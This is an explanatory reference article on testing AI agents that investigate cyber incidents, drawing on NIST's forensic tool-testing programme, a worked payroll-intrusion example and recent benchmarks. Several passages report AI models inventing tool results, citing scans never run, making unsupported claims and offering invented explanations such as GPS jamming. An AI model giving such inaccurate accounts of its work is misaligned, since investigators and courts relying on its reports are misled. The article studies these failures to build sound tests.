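# Building Credible Test Corpora for AI Agents That Investigate Cyber Incidents

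## What an AI investigator does and what testing one requires

An AI investigator is a language model with software tools that examines digital evidence after a suspected computer intrusion and reports what happened, choosing its own steps. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue or respond to text. The investigator's work draws on two related fields. Digital forensics recovers and interprets data from computers while keeping the data intact. Incident response contains an intrusion and repairs the damage. In larger organisations, much of this work is done by a security operations centre, a team that monitors the organisation's systems and reviews the warnings from its monitoring software.

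AI investigators already work on live cases. Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) built one inside the security operations centre of a large university and describe it in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*. Analysts there ran 108 cases through it between late April and the end of July 2026, and often filed its draft report as their own. Anyone acting on such reports would want to know how often they are right. Measuring that requires a test corpus, which is a set of evidence files with tasks, an answer key and scoring rules.

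### One incident, from alert to report

This section uses an invented case to introduce its terms. On a Monday afternoon, a payroll clerk at a small manufacturer follows a link in an email and types her password into a fake login page. At 02:14 on Tuesday, someone uses the password to log in to her office computer from an address abroad. Seven minutes later, the intruder creates a scheduled task, an instruction that makes Windows run a program at set times. The task has the harmless-sounding name "UpdateCheck". Every hour it runs a script that contacts a server outside the company, so the intruder keeps access even if the clerk changes her password. The intruder then opens the payroll folder on the company's file server, packs 412 files into an archive on the clerk's computer, sends the archive out and deletes it.

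Nobody at the company knows any of this yet. They have only an alert, an automatic warning that some activity matched a rule. It lists a new scheduled task, an unusual command, the clerk's computer and the time, 02:21. Alerts in tests give about as little detail. *LEGION* (Amouyal, Glick and colleagues, 2026) includes a sample from its benchmark of simulated companies in which the investigator gets one email address, a time and a request to establish the full scope and impact.

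NIST, the US standards institute, divides forensic work into collection, examination, analysis and reporting in its *Guide to Integrating Forensic Techniques into Incident Response*. During collection in the invented case, staff make exact copies, called images, of the clerk's disk and her computer's memory to use as evidence. The memory holds the running programs and open connections, which are lost when the machine loses power. Staff also export logs, which are dated records of events such as logins and connections. During examination, separate forensic tools turn this material into readable lists of logins, deleted files and the connections in the memory image. Each trace they extract is an artefact, such as the log entry for the 02:14 login or the small file that defines "UpdateCheck".

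During analysis, the investigator works out what the artefacts mean together. A login from abroad is unremarkable if the clerk is on holiday with her laptop, but more suspicious if it comes seven minutes before a strange scheduled task. The final report consists of findings, each a single factual claim, such as "someone outside the company used the clerk's account at 02:14 on Tuesday".

Suppose the company gives everything after collection to an AI investigator. The model reads the alert and a list of available tools, then writes a request, say for all logins to the clerk's account since Monday. Other software runs the tool and returns the output. The model reads it and writes the next request, repeating this cycle until it writes the report. Protocol SIFT, for example, connects a model to more than 200 tools. It is the framework behind *Find Evil!*, a contest held in 2026 by the SANS Institute,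 a cybersecurity training organisation.

The harness is the software around the model. It gives the model its tools, limits what the model may do and records its actions. *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), Hugging Face's glossary for practitioners, explains that a model alone keeps no memory between calls and can only request a tool; the harness has to carry out the request. The harness can also refuse it. The harness that Banstola and colleagues built offers a fixed set of read-only functions, so a run that goes wrong wastes an investigation but changes nothing on the university's systems.

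This division matters to a tester because an agent's reliability depends on both halves. Evaluating an agent (a model that acts through tools) means evaluating the harness and the model together, according to *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. A score therefore applies only to the pairing that was tested. At the university, the researchers revised the standing instructions and swapped the model during the deployment, and analysts could write their own instructions, so a test in May would have been weak evidence about some of the investigations in July.

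### A tool, a script and an investigator

Suppose the report on the payroll case does not mention that the intruder deleted the archive. The forensic tool may have failed to list the deleted file. The model may have written a script to read the disk records, and the script had a bug. Or the tool may have listed the file, but the investigator overlooked it. Each of these faults leaves the same gap in the report, but each needs a different fix and a different test to catch it beforehand.

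A forensic tool extracts data, and if the job is narrow enough, a tester can write down the correct output in advance. *AutoDFBench 1.0* (Wickramasekara, Mihiranga and colleagues, 2025) automates tests of this kind from NIST's Computer Forensics Tool Testing programme. In one test, the tool searches a disk image for the word "DireWolf", and the expected result includes text lines 0896, 0898 and 0900. The tool makes an error if it misses an expected line or returns one that isn't expected.

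A script that an AI writes can go through the same test, and AutoDFBench 1.0 accepts output from both scripts and established tools. But a script written for the current case lacks an established tool's history of testing and use. Cyber Triage's *DFIR+AI 2026 Challenge Winners*, a forensic software maker's review of twelve examples of AI in investigations, describes one such script failing. An entrant gave Claude four files from a drone data set that held more than 80 relevant ones, and Claude worked out the unfamiliar format and wrote a program to read it. The program placed the drone over the Strait of Hormuz, where it had never flown, and Claude attributed other errors to GPS jamming. With the full data set, Claude got the location right.

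The jamming story goes beyond extraction because it is a conclusion, which is what an investigator adds. In another entry in the same challenge, Google's Gemini model mistook the letters "DC" for a domain controller, the server that manages accounts on a Windows network, when they referred to the Windows XP recycle bin. Even if a search for those letters had worked perfectly, this conclusion would have been wrong.

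The challenge's judges had only screenshots and a description of each entry, so they often could not tell what the AI had done from what the underlying tools had done. Anyone testing an AI investigator needs the transcript, Anthropic's term for the complete record of one attempt, including tool calls, outputs and intermediate reasoning.

An investigator's tasks also vary in scope. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) separates alert triage, which means deciding only whether an alert is a false alarm, from deep analysis, which means reconstructing the incident. Its triage set has 135 alerts with one question each, and its deep analysis set has 25 incidents with 229 questions in total. The best of eleven models answered every question correctly in only 8 of the 25 incidents. Those models date from 2025 and earlier, and newer ones may well do better, but even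 a good triage score would not measure whether a model can reconstruct an incident.

### Scoring the invented report

Ground truth is what the evidence contains and what happened, known independently of the system under test. For the payroll case, it is the story above. The answer key is the written list of findings that the scorer expects, and it may cover only part of the ground truth. If the intruder also glanced at the clerk's calendar, for example, the tester might not list it. Writing the key takes judgement. Security engineers labelled cases for *SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Amazon Web Services. They agreed on 94.2 per cent of verdicts (attack or false alarm), but their lists of the findings that required real investigation overlapped by only 81.3 per cent on average.

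A key for the payroll case might have ten entries.

| Expected finding | Where the evidence lies | Reported? |
|---|---|---|
| The clerk entered her password on a counterfeit page | Browser history on the disk image | No |
| Someone used her account at 02:14 on Tuesday | Login log | Yes |
| The login came from an address abroad | Remote access log | Yes |
| The intruder created the task "UpdateCheck" at 02:21 | Task file on the disk image | Yes |
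| The task runs a script every hour | Task file on the disk image | Yes |
| The script contacts an outside server | Memory image | Yes |
| The intruder opened the payroll folder | File server log | No |
| The intruder packed 412 files into an archive | Command log | Yes |
| The archive left the company's network | Firewall log | No |
| The intruder deleted the archive | Deleted-file records on the disk image | No |

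The AI investigator's report has eight findings, of which six match the key and two are false. One false finding lists the company's own nightly backup among the intruder's actions. The other attributes the script to a well-known family of malicious software that was never on the machine. The report also lacks four expected findings. It therefore has six true positives (TP), two false positives (FP) and four false negatives (FN).

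Precision is the share of reported findings that are correct:

precision = TP / (TP + FP) = 6 / 8 = 0.75

Recall is the share of expected findings that the investigator reported:

recall = TP / (TP + FN) = 6 / 10 = 0.60

F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean, an average that stays close to the lower value:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.90 / 1.35 ≈ 0.67

The harmonic mean is useful when precision and recall are far apart. An investigator that reported only the 02:14 login would have a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1. The ordinary average of those is 0.55, which looks respectable, while the harmonic mean, F1, is 0.18.

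An agent can easily score well on precision alone by reporting almost nothing, or on recall alone by listing everything it sees. Real AI investigators lean towards recall. In the main experiments of Amouyal and colleagues, five agent designs found between 82 and 88 per cent of the attack's indicators of compromise (network addresses, web domains and similar traces of an intruder), but only 61 to 72 per cent of the indicators they reported belonged to the attack. A team that blocked every address on such a list would also block many legitimate ones.

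None of the three scores measures how much a finding matters. The report on the payroll case missed the archive leaving the network, which probably decides whether the company must tell its staff that strangers have their pay records. The scores would be the same if the investigator had caught that and missed the hourly schedule instead.

### Judging a report without the key

Without the table, the reader has eight well-written findings, each with a time and a machine, and the two false ones look like the six true ones. The reader could calculate precision by patiently checking all eight against the evidence, but this would not give recall, because nothing in the report identifies the four omissions.

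Even checking the AI's work is harder than it sounds. The university analysts whom Banstola and colleagues studied at first distrusted the AI's summaries of database lookups. The summaries were correct, but a model can invent a lookup result that looks the same as a real one, so analysts could only be sure by repeating the lookup. The researchers then had the harness attach a screenshot of every page it consulted, and use rose from three cases in roughly the first four weeks to 105 in the following two months. Analysts reused at least 95 per cent of the draft text in 59 of the 108 cases.

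The analysts reviewed the AI's drafts critically, keeping its verdict in only 72 cases and striking out its recommended action in 34. One draft they overruled named a piece of malware as present on a computer because the alert's reference notes had linked to a sample of it. But reuse measures acceptance, and the researchers caution that analysts who had read the AI's reasoning could not serve as independent judges of its accuracy. A screenshot proves that a lookup took place but cannot show which lookups were missed.

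That blind spot is known as automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output while discounting contradictory information. The report cites research in settings such as aviation in which people overlooked problems that the automated system had failed to flag. *GenAI Mirage* (2023) cites work by Sunde and Dror in which digital forensic examiners drew inconsistent conclusions from identical data, so comparing an AI investigator's findings with one human report measures agreement with that human, not whether the findings are correct.

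A correct verdict is also weaker evidence of a good investigation than it seems. "Malicious scheduled task on the clerk's computer" is true but adds little to the alert. Begimher and colleagues call this alert parroting. Their own agent recognised 97.1 per cent of the real attacks in their benchmark, but in those cases it covered only 41.9 per cent of the findings that required looking beyond the alert.

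Public demonstrations usually offer less than this. At the RSA security conference in 2026, Rob T. Lee of SANS Institute ran his own prototype on a compromised computer and had a full analysis of its disk in 14 minutes and 27 seconds. SANS Institute puts the time needed by hand at a week or longer in *SANS Names the Five Winners of Find Evil!* (2026) and at a day in *The tools are free. The code is open. The excuse is gone*. Neither account reports how many findings were expected, correct or missed, and SANS itself says the audience doubted whether a responder could act on the result. A judge in the contest that followed reported that the eventual winner found 119 of 143 artefacts, a recall of 0.83, but its precision is unknown.

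A developer who stages a test also chooses the evidence, usually knows the answers and decides what counts as success, so checking the AI's results can become circular without anyone intending it. One entrant in Cyber Triage's challenge verified the AI's results against a data file, but the file came from the same forensic product that had supplied the AI's input.

Makers of forensic software faced the same suspicion long before language models. Since 2000, NIST's testing programme has responded by testing such software against written requirements, using evidence whose contents are known, and publishing the failures. How much of that method can testers apply to a system that chooses its own steps and answers in prose? Why is a developer's own demonstration weak evidence of reliability, and has anyone measured how much it overstates that reliability?

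## How forensic tools are tested against a written specification

The Computer Forensics Tool Testing programme (CFTT) at NIST tests the products that investigators use to copy, search and recover digital evidence. Lyle, one of the programme's computer scientists, says in his talk *Tool Validation* (2018) that it began in 2000, while the Office of Justice Programs (2017), part of the US Justice Department, says 1999.

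Police and courts both needed this testing. US judges weigh scientific testimony by criteria from *Daubert*, a 1993 Supreme Court case. The criteria include whether anyone has tested the method, whether it has a known error rate and whether other experts accept it. Lyle explained that examiners were confident in their tools, but that saying "I know it works" was not enough in court without objective support.

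At first the industry had no standard to test forensic tools against, so NIST's staff began by listing acceptable and unacceptable behaviours for each forensic function, as Lyle recalled in Route Fifty's *NIST's goal* (2006). Once agreed, such a list is a written specification of what a tool of a given kind must do. Checking whether a product meets the specification is called conformance testing, and NIST adopted this approach in its *General Test Methodology for Computer Forensic Tools* (2001).

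A steering committee from law enforcement chooses which categories of tool to cover and which products to test, though vendors may request a test. NIST's *Methodology Overview* (2017) describes the rest of the process. NIST and law enforcement staff draft a specification for one category, such as disk imaging, and post it online for comment. After revising it, NIST acquires a tool, reads its documentation, selects the tests that suit its features, runs them and writes a report. The committee and the vendor review the report before the Department of Homeland Security publishes it.

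### From a requirement to an expected result

String search is a good example because the task is simple. An examiner enters a word, and the tool lists every place where it occurs on a disk image. The first basic requirement in NIST's *Forensic String Searching Tool Requirements Specification* (public draft, 2008) is that the response to a query "is equal to the match set for the query". The response is the set of hits the tool returns, and the match set is every string on the image that fits the query.

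NIST's *Forensic String Searching Tool Test Assertions and Test Plan* (2018) has one test assertion for extra hits and another for missing ones. A test assertion is a single statement, derived from the specification, that a tester can check after a test run. If R is the response and M is the match set, then

R = M if and only if R ⊆ M and M ⊆ R

The first half, R ⊆ M, is assertion SS-CA-01, which requires every hit to belong to the match set. The second, M ⊆ R, is SS-CA-02, which requires every member of the match set to be among the hits. For a tool that returns at least one hit, SS-CA-01 holds exactly when precision is 1, and SS-CA-02 holds exactly when recall is 1. Three more assertions require the tool to identify each file or other object that contains a hit, give the hit's location accurately and display the right characters.

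A test case is a set-up, a procedure and expected results that together check one or more assertions. The simplest is a case-sensitive search for "DireWolf" that covers only ASCII, the basic encoding for English text.

The tester knows the right answer because NIST built the evidence. NIST's staff first overwrote the entire source drive with zeros so that no old text could produce a stray match. They then divided the drive into separate storage areas, called partitions, and put each target string in at least one current and one deleted text file in every partition. Two disk images made this way cover file systems from Windows and the Unix family, which includes Linux and macOS.

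Suppose the match set for "DireWolf" had three members. A tool that returned only two of them would satisfy SS-CA-01 but fail SS-CA-02. If it returned all three plus an unrelated line, it would fail SS-CA-01 and satisfy SS-CA-02.

Other cases aim at particular weaknesses:

| Search | Correct behaviour | Mistake the case can expose |
|---|---|---|
| "Wolf" as a whole word | Report "Wolf" but not "DireWolf" | Matching part of a longer word |
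| "California", split between two fragments of a file | Report the word | Reading the disk in physical order instead of following the file |
| Text in a small file stored inside the file system's own index | Report the word | Searching only the areas where files normally lie |
| "plan" and its inflected forms | Report "planning" but not "planet" | Treating every word with the same opening letters as related |

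Lyle (2012), in *Computer Forensics Tool Testing*, describes assertions as "atomic tests", each checking one thing. With a single assertion that "the tool searches correctly", both faulty tools in the "DireWolf" example would fail, and the result would not show how their faults differ. The difference matters to users because an extra hit takes up some of an examiner's time, while a missing hit may leave the case without a piece of evidence that nobody knows to look for. The toolmaker also needs to know which fault to repair.

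One test case can check many assertions. NIST's *Digital Data Acquisition Tool Test Assertions and Test Plan* (2005) covers disk imaging, and its first case checks up to thirteen assertions, including whether the tool copied every visible sector, whether it copied them accurately and whether its log is correct. The tester runs the copy once but records a result for each assertion.

Specifications also separate core features, which every tool in the category must have, from optional ones. The 2008 string-search draft has two basic requirements and seventeen optional ones. Many of the optional requirements apply only if the tool offers a particular feature. For example, if a tool can search for inflected forms, its matches must be at least as good as those of a published algorithm. If a tool lacks that feature, the tester skips the case and does not count it as a failure.

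Comparing tools is awkward because two tools can each pass every case that applies to them and still have been tested quite differently. The 2005 plan defines 26 cases and works out which would apply to three imaginary products. The simplest product gets six cases, and the one with the most features gets thirteen.

### A missing sector

One of the programme's earliest reports, the National Institute of Justice's *Test Results for Disk Imaging Tools* (2002), covers dd, a free program that copies data exactly and that examiners used to make disk images. The report identifies the product as dd from GNU fileutils 4.0.36, provided with Red Hat Linux 7.1. It describes the five test computers, down to the motherboard, and lists each hard drive's model and number of sectors.

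For each case, the tester filled a source disk with known values and calculated its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the data change. The tester then ran dd, compared the copy with the source sector by sector, and calculated the source's hash again. The specification's four top-level requirements were that the tool make an exact copy or image, leave the original unaltered, log read or write errors, and have correct documentation.

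In all 32 cases the source was unaltered, and NIST found no errors in the documentation. But in 14 cases the last sector (512 bytes) was missing from the copy. In case 8, for instance, the source and destination were drives of the same model, each with 17,938,985 sectors. After the copy, the final sector on the destination still held its old contents.

Whenever dd should have copied an odd number of sectors, it missed the last one, but it copied even numbers of sectors in full. The report's summary describes the fault as affecting sources with an odd number of sectors, but the detailed results suggest it is slightly wider. In case 14, the source was a type of drive whose listed examples all had an even number of sectors. The destination was a smaller drive with an odd number, and dd left its last sector unwritten too. Readers can work this out only because the report gives results for each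 case and describes the equipment.

Tests traced the fault to the software beneath dd, either the kernel (the core of the operating system) or a driver. In January 2002 farmer dude (2002) reproduced notes from those tests in *dd failure odd sectors, block addressing of 1024 question*, a post to the Linux kernel's mailing list. On FreeBSD, a different operating system, dd read all 17,938,985 sectors of the same model of drive, so a single verdict on dd would have been wrong for one of the two systems. A month later bcling (2002) reported the kernel bug to Red Hat in *Kernel unable to access last sector of odd sized devices*. NIST later tested dd with FreeBSD as a separate product, and the National Institute of Justice's *Test Results for Disk Imaging Tools* (2004) covers that combination.

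The last sector is unlikely to hold data, according to the notes in the mailing-list post, and the 2002 report says that ordinary software on many systems cannot reach it anyway. The notes still recommend capturing it. An examiner who would otherwise believe the copy was complete can learn of the gap from the report, then use another tool for that sector or explain its absence in court.

NIST staff did not test the assertions that require a read or write error, so the report does not show whether dd handles a damaged disk properly. The report marks these assertions "not tested" and uses different wording for features that dd lacks. NIST's template for reports on mobile-phone tools now puts a summary of significant anomalies in the first section.

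### Checking the tests and sharing them

A faulty test can fail a sound tool or pass a bad one. The 2001 methodology cites ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, which requires laboratories to confirm that any method they devise suits its intended use. CFTT had no standard method to adopt, so it devised its own and planned to publish its procedures and test software along with the specifications so that others could inspect them.

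The measuring software needs its own tests, since a program that compares two disks could miss a difference. *Forensic Software Testing Support Tools* (Gavrila and Fong) sets out a test plan for the programme's support software. By 2006, a CFTT report required validated measurement tools with a design document and a record of their own checks, according to a presentation on the programme (NIST, 2006).

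Under this method, a result is repeatable if the same test gives it again on the same computer and disk, and reproducible if someone else gets it with different equipment. NIST's *CFTT Raw Test Files* provides the log files behind many of the reports, so outsiders can check NIST's work without rerunning the tests.

A high score doesn't guarantee that a tool's output is usable. Lyle's 2018 talk describes a test of file carving, which recovers files from raw disk data by recognising their format. One tool recovered eight TIFF pictures with an F score of 1.00, the F1 measure from the payroll example applied to disk sectors. Only one of the pictures would open. The tool had replaced the last sector of each picture with noise, and a TIFF viewer needs that sector. CFTT therefore counts the correct sectors and also has two people independently check whether each picture can be viewed. Both measures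 are needed here because the score doesn't show that seven pictures are unusable, and the viewing check doesn't show that an expert might be able to repair them.

Lyle also warned against running several tools on data from old investigations and treating their combined output as the right answer. That output may be wrong, and the old data may lack the features that a test needs. NIST publishes reference images for this reason.

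One institute cannot test every tool this way, and laboratories that ran their own tests were duplicating each other's work. NIST (2015) explained that these laboratories could not easily pool their results because their test methods and report formats differed. To address this, NIST created Federated Testing, which packages NIST's test suites so that other laboratories can run them. It launched in November 2015 with a test suite for disk imaging.

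NIST's *Federated Testing Project* describes a downloadable package for testing forensic tools. An examiner starts a computer from the package, then chooses a type of tool and the features to test. The software generates the test cases, gives instructions for running them and produces a report in a common format. The laboratory can send the report and its log files to NIST, whose staff review both before publishing. A second laboratory that uses the same features can then rely on the first one's results.

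Sharing is voluntary, and NIST's original proposal allowed laboratories to keep their reports private. This makes participation easier, but readers of the public reports cannot know how many private ones exist or whether their results were less favourable.

### What a pass means

A pass means that one version of a tool met the stated requirements in the cases the tester ran and the environment the report describes. It is weak evidence about the next version, so CFTT tests versions separately. The National Institute of Justice's *The Computer Forensic Tool Testing Project* lists results for versions 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8 of a Canadian police software tool that protects disks from changes.

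A pass also doesn't show that an examiner will use the tool properly. The string-search specification excludes proper and improper use from its scope, so an examiner can search for the wrong word with a tool that has passed every test. A pass doesn't guarantee complete evidence either. Guttman, who spoke for NIST in Forensic Focus' *New NIST Forensic Tests Help Ensure High-Quality Copies of Digital Evidence*, noted that courts can admit incomplete evidence, but in her view copying must not introduce errors "that no one can see".

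Lyle argued that a single error rate, which courts often want, is the wrong thing to ask for with most forensic software. Rates suit methods whose mistakes are partly random, whereas software errors are systematic because software usually does the same thing every time it gets the same input. In NIST's tests, dd missed a sector in 14 of 32 cases, an error rate of 44 per cent, but it did so only, and always, when the number of sectors was odd. The rate therefore depended on which drives NIST happened to have in the laboratory. A report that dd loses the last sector when the number is odd is far more useful than the rate.

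### Objections to the method

The method is slow. Lyle's 2012 talk describes a modest test plan for disk imaging, with four types of partition, four types of connection, two kinds of destination and three error conditions. Testing every combination takes 4 × 4 × 2 × 3 = 96 runs, which at three hours each would take about seven working weeks for one version of one tool. According to the mailing-list notes, one of the dd tests was run on 30 August 2001, a year before the report came out. The public drafts of the string-search requirements and test plan quoted above are ten years apart.

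Testers can save time by running just enough cases for every pair of settings to occur together at least once, instead of every possible combination. Lyle recommends this, though it can miss a fault that occurs only when three particular settings are combined. Federated Testing spreads the work of running the tests over more people, but it helps less with the slowest part, which is agreeing on what a tool should do.

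The tests are also narrow. NIST says that fully testing the pattern language many search tools accept would be a major undertaking, so the string-search plan has only two basic cases for it. Some functions are hard to specify at all because, as Lyle acknowledged, they may have no single correct behaviour. CFTT found a sensible compromise for write blockers, devices that let an examiner read a disk without changing it. A write blocker must stop every command that would write to the disk and allow at least one that reads it. For all other commands, the report describes what the device does. The tests are narrow partly because they need definite answers, and NIST can state the correct result of a search for "DireWolf" only because the task is so small.

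Test results also go out of date quickly, because new tool versions, phones, apps and file systems appear constantly. Lyle addresses this by writing test cases as templates in which one element can change, so testers can rerun an existing test on a new file system instead of writing another. The templates keep the tests current, but old reports still become outdated.

Another complaint is that the results are hard to compare, because CFTT reports describe behaviour and do not rank products. Wickramasekara and colleagues see a lack of standardisation in how the field validates its tools, and their AutoDFBench 1.0 adds scores in five of the programme's areas. Laboratories do use the descriptive reports to choose between products. In *NIST Tests Forensic Methods For Getting Data From Damaged Mobile Phones*, Ayers of NIST told Forensic Focus that a report can show that one tool will do better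 than another in a particular case. An overall score is quicker to read, but averaging would hide a fault like the missing sector. It is best to use both, starting with the score for a first comparison and then using the list of anomalies to decide.

### The programme in 2025 and 2026

CFTT is still active, and much of its recent published work concerns phones. NIST's *Mobile Devices* lists 14 reports dated between March and August 2025 on tools that extract data from phones, compared with two for all of 2024. Several retest familiar products, such as Belkasoft Evidence Center X, which has a May report on version 2.5 and an August report on version 2.7. For 2025, NIST also planned to extend its tests to data from payment apps such as Venmo and messaging services such as Signal and Discord.

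Federated Testing now has suites for disk imaging, string search, write blocking, phone extraction and preparing storage media for reuse. A lighter version for Windows adds tests for recovering data from SQLite, a database format common in phone apps. Other parts have moved slowly. When NIST updated its page of raw log files in May 2026, the entries for file carving and deleted-file recovery were still marked "Pending".

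The programme now also covers cloud services, through a NIST specification for tools that log in to an online account and extract its contents. Like the earlier categories, this one concerns obtaining data. Interpreting the data is still the examiner's job, and CFTT's specifications include no test of how well anyone does it.

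## Writing test assertions for an AI investigator

Researchers can already use NIST's test data to score an AI on extracting data. AutoDFBench 1.0, a benchmark by Wickramasekara and colleagues, covers five CFTT areas: string search, deleted-file recovery, file carving, the Windows registry (where Windows stores its settings) and SQLite databases. Its 63 test cases are divided into 10,968 scenarios. The benchmark averages the F1 scores of the cases within each area, then averages the five area scores into one overall score.

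That last step weights the areas equally, so deleted-file recovery, with 8,147 scenarios, and the registry, with 49, each contribute a fifth of the overall score. To see how a script handles deleted files, a reader needs the score for that area alone.

The answer key for string search comes from NIST, which publishes the lines that a correct search returns. For the registry, NIST publishes only the registry files, so the researchers extracted their contents with regipy, an open-source program, and used the result as the key. They made the SQLite key in a similar way with DB Browser for SQLite.

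To check the registry answer key, which they produced with regipy, the researchers scored a second program, python-registry, against it. Python-registry scored about 0.95 in most cases, but 0.25 in one and 0.0036 in another. The researchers take the comparison as support for the key, but a low score shows only that the two programs disagree, not which one is right. If regipy misreads a registry file, a correct tool will score lower than one that makes the same mistake.

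Gaps in the data left ten of the 63 cases wholly or partly unscored: six in deleted-file recovery, one in file carving and three in the registry. The experiments tested the scoring and did not rank AI systems. For string search, the researchers submitted NIST's own expected lines and got an F1 of 1 in all ten cases. This is a sensible check of the scorer, but it is not evidence of how well any AI performs.

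DFIR-Metric (2025), a related benchmark that Wickramasekara and colleagues discuss, did test AI models. It has 700 multiple-choice questions on forensics, a set of puzzles with hidden answers, and 500 tasks in which the model writes a Python script to work with NIST's string-search data. The leading models answered about 93 per cent of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but no model's scripts produced the correct output on more than five of the string-search tasks. Those models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, and current ones write much better code, so the scores are out of date. They are still a good reason not to accept a knowledge test as evidence of practical skill.

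The scoring of the puzzles remains more useful. A correct answer earned one point, a skipped question earned nothing and a wrong answer lost two points. If a model has a probability p of being right, guessing earns it p − 2(1 − p) points on average. This is positive only when p is above two thirds, so a model that is less sure than that should score better by skipping the question.

### What goes wrong in AI-written reports

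Both benchmarks test only extraction or short answers, and AutoDFBench 1.0 does not judge the meaning or context of a result. A specification for an investigator has to cover the findings in its report. *Digital Investigation Techniques* (Lyle, Guttman and colleagues, 2022), NIST's review of the field's scientific basis, recommends analysing what can go wrong with a technique and choosing test cases accordingly. Two experiments published in October 2026 provide much of that analysis for AI-written reports.

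The first, *Evidence-Grounded LLM-Assisted Android Mobile Forensic Reporting* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), gave three models the same evidence from Android phones. The models did not search the phones, so the experiment tests report writing, not a whole investigation. The researchers split the six reports into 612 claims and checked each against the evidence. They found 424 claims supported, 163 unsupported, four contradicted and four overstated or incomplete, and excluded the other 17.

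For one phone, the researchers had listed 27 facts that a report should contain, and all three models reported all 27. On recall alone, the models would have tied. Their citations were very different:

| Model | Expected facts reported | Valid citations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 27 of 27 | 168 of 189 |
| Qwen | 27 of 27 | 145 of 189 |
| Llama | 27 of 27 | 0 of 135 |

Llama's report had the right facts but gave readers no working way to trace them. The specification therefore needs one assertion for content and another for citations.

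Valid citations are not enough either. *Evaluating the Reliability of Digital Forensic Evidence Discovered by Large Language Model* (2026) describes a system that links a model's findings to the original sources. Das and colleagues object that such links do not establish whether each sentence in a report is supported or overstated. A sentence can cite a real log entry and still claim far more than the entry records.

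For the other phone in their experiment, the researchers deliberately used only technical and contextual records, from which their rules allowed no reportable facts. The models still made 65 claims about the phone, of which 38 were unsupported and one was contradicted. The researchers call this a stress test, not a typical case, and an unsupported claim is not necessarily an accusation. Still, the result suggests that models asked to write a report tend to include findings even when there is nothing to report.

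*Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used saved logs of AI agents working at a simulated bank to test whether models report when the evidence is insufficient. In one case, an agent read a bill, took the account number from it and sent a payment. The agent also recorded that it had relied on an input labelled "in-3". The label probably refers to the bill, but only a table that links labels to records can confirm this. An investigator without the table should answer that the evidence does not show which record the agent cited.

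The researchers withheld the table and questioned two models. One of them, Sonnet, correctly located the value in question in all 64 cases. Answering the question about the citation required the table in 28 cases, and Sonnet made an unsupported claim in 26 of them. 22 of those claims happened to be right.

Ordinary marking would reward those 22 guesses because it gives a point whenever the model's answer matches the complete records. Yun and colleagues add a second mark, given when the model's answer matches the one that the supplied evidence justifies, which may be "insufficient evidence". In the bank example, Sonnet gave the same answer with and without the table. It earned the first mark both times, but the second only when it had the table.

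This rule is strict, because an analyst would probably like to know that "in-3" is likely to be the bill. The report can include that guess if it is labeled as a guess. *Testing digital forensic data processing tools*, an article on a practitioners' blog, argues for the same rule in ordinary software. If a user deletes a file from a folder called "somedir" and the folder is later renamed "newdir", some tools will list the deleted file under "newdir", a location it never had. The article recommends that the tool disclose that it inferred the location, and how.

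The article also gives an example of a silent omission. The program fls listed the contents of a test disk but left out two files in one folder. When the author asked it to list that folder alone, it reported an error. An investigator that relied on the full listing would have no reason to suspect anything was missing.

### Eight illustrative assertions

The table turns these failures into a short specification. It is this reference's own illustration, and no standards body has adopted it.

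| No. | Assertion | Check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The investigator leaves every evidence file unchanged | Compare the hash of each file before and after the run |
| 2 | Every finding cites at least one artefact, and every cited artefact exists | Look up each citation in the evidence with a script |
| 3 | The cited artefact supports the wording of the finding | Two people compare them independently and then resolve any disagreement |
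| 4 | The report labels each inference and gives its basis | Look for statements that go beyond what the artefact records |
| 5 | The report lists every supplied source that the investigator did not examine or could not read | Compare the list of evidence with the transcript and the report |
| 6 | The report contains every finding that the answer key marks as essential | Compare the report with the key |
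| 7 | When the evidence contains only ordinary activity, the investigator accuses nobody | Run it on a benign case |
| 8 | When the evidence cannot settle a question, the report leaves it open | Remove the deciding artefact from a copy of the evidence and run the investigator again |

The first assertion comes almost directly from CFTT's tests of disk imaging. A script can also check the second if the harness gives each artefact a unique identifier. Most of the others need a person to judge them, or at least a scoring method that people have checked.

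The third check can have more than two outcomes. *GSAR* (2026), a method for checking AI-written investigation reports, sorts claims into four classes: grounded, ungrounded, contradicted and complementary. Its judge can also leave a report unscored if the input is malformed or has too little evidence. For a pass-or-fail result, the tester would count only grounded claims as passes but record the other classes, since a contradicted claim is a worse fault than one that lacks a source.

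In the payroll case, for example, suppose that each of the report's eight findings, two of them false, came with a citation, and that the tester kept the transcript.

| Assertion | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Evidence unchanged | Pass | All hashes match |
| 2. Citations exist | Fail | The finding about a family of malicious software cites a scan that no tool ran |
| 3. Wording supported | Fail | The log entry behind one "intruder" action shows the company's own backup account |
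| 4. Inferences labelled | Fail | The task file names the clerk's account, but the report presents the intruder's role as a recorded fact |
| 5. Unexamined sources listed | Fail | The investigator never opened the file server log or the firewall log, and the report omits this |
| 6. Essential findings present | Fail | The report does not mention that the archive left the network |
| 7. Benign case | Not tested | This needs evidence from a computer without an intrusion |
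| 8. Open questions | Not tested | This needs a second copy of the evidence |

The two false findings lowered the report's precision equally but have different causes. A harness could catch the invented scan and reject the finding before anyone read it. The backup entry is real, but the investigator misunderstood it, which is harder to prevent.

The fourth result concerns a true finding, that the intruder created the scheduled task. The report earned full credit for it under precision and recall, but the task file records only an account name. The link to the intruder depends on the login from abroad seven minutes earlier, which a lawyer for someone accused of the intrusion would want to know.

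The fifth assertion is hard to apply because it doesn't make clear what counts as a source. The investigator opened the disk image but never looked at the browser history on it, so a tester couldn't say whether it had examined that source. The tester would have to define a source more narrowly, perhaps as one type of artefact on one machine. CFTT's drafts have had similar problems with wording. According to *Testing digital forensic data processing tools*, a requirement to interpret data "without modification" leaves unclear whether a tool may show a time in a different time zone.

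The assertions also depend on each other. An empty report would satisfy assertions 2, 3 and 4 because it has no findings to violate them. Only the requirement for essential findings and the list of unexamined sources would expose it.

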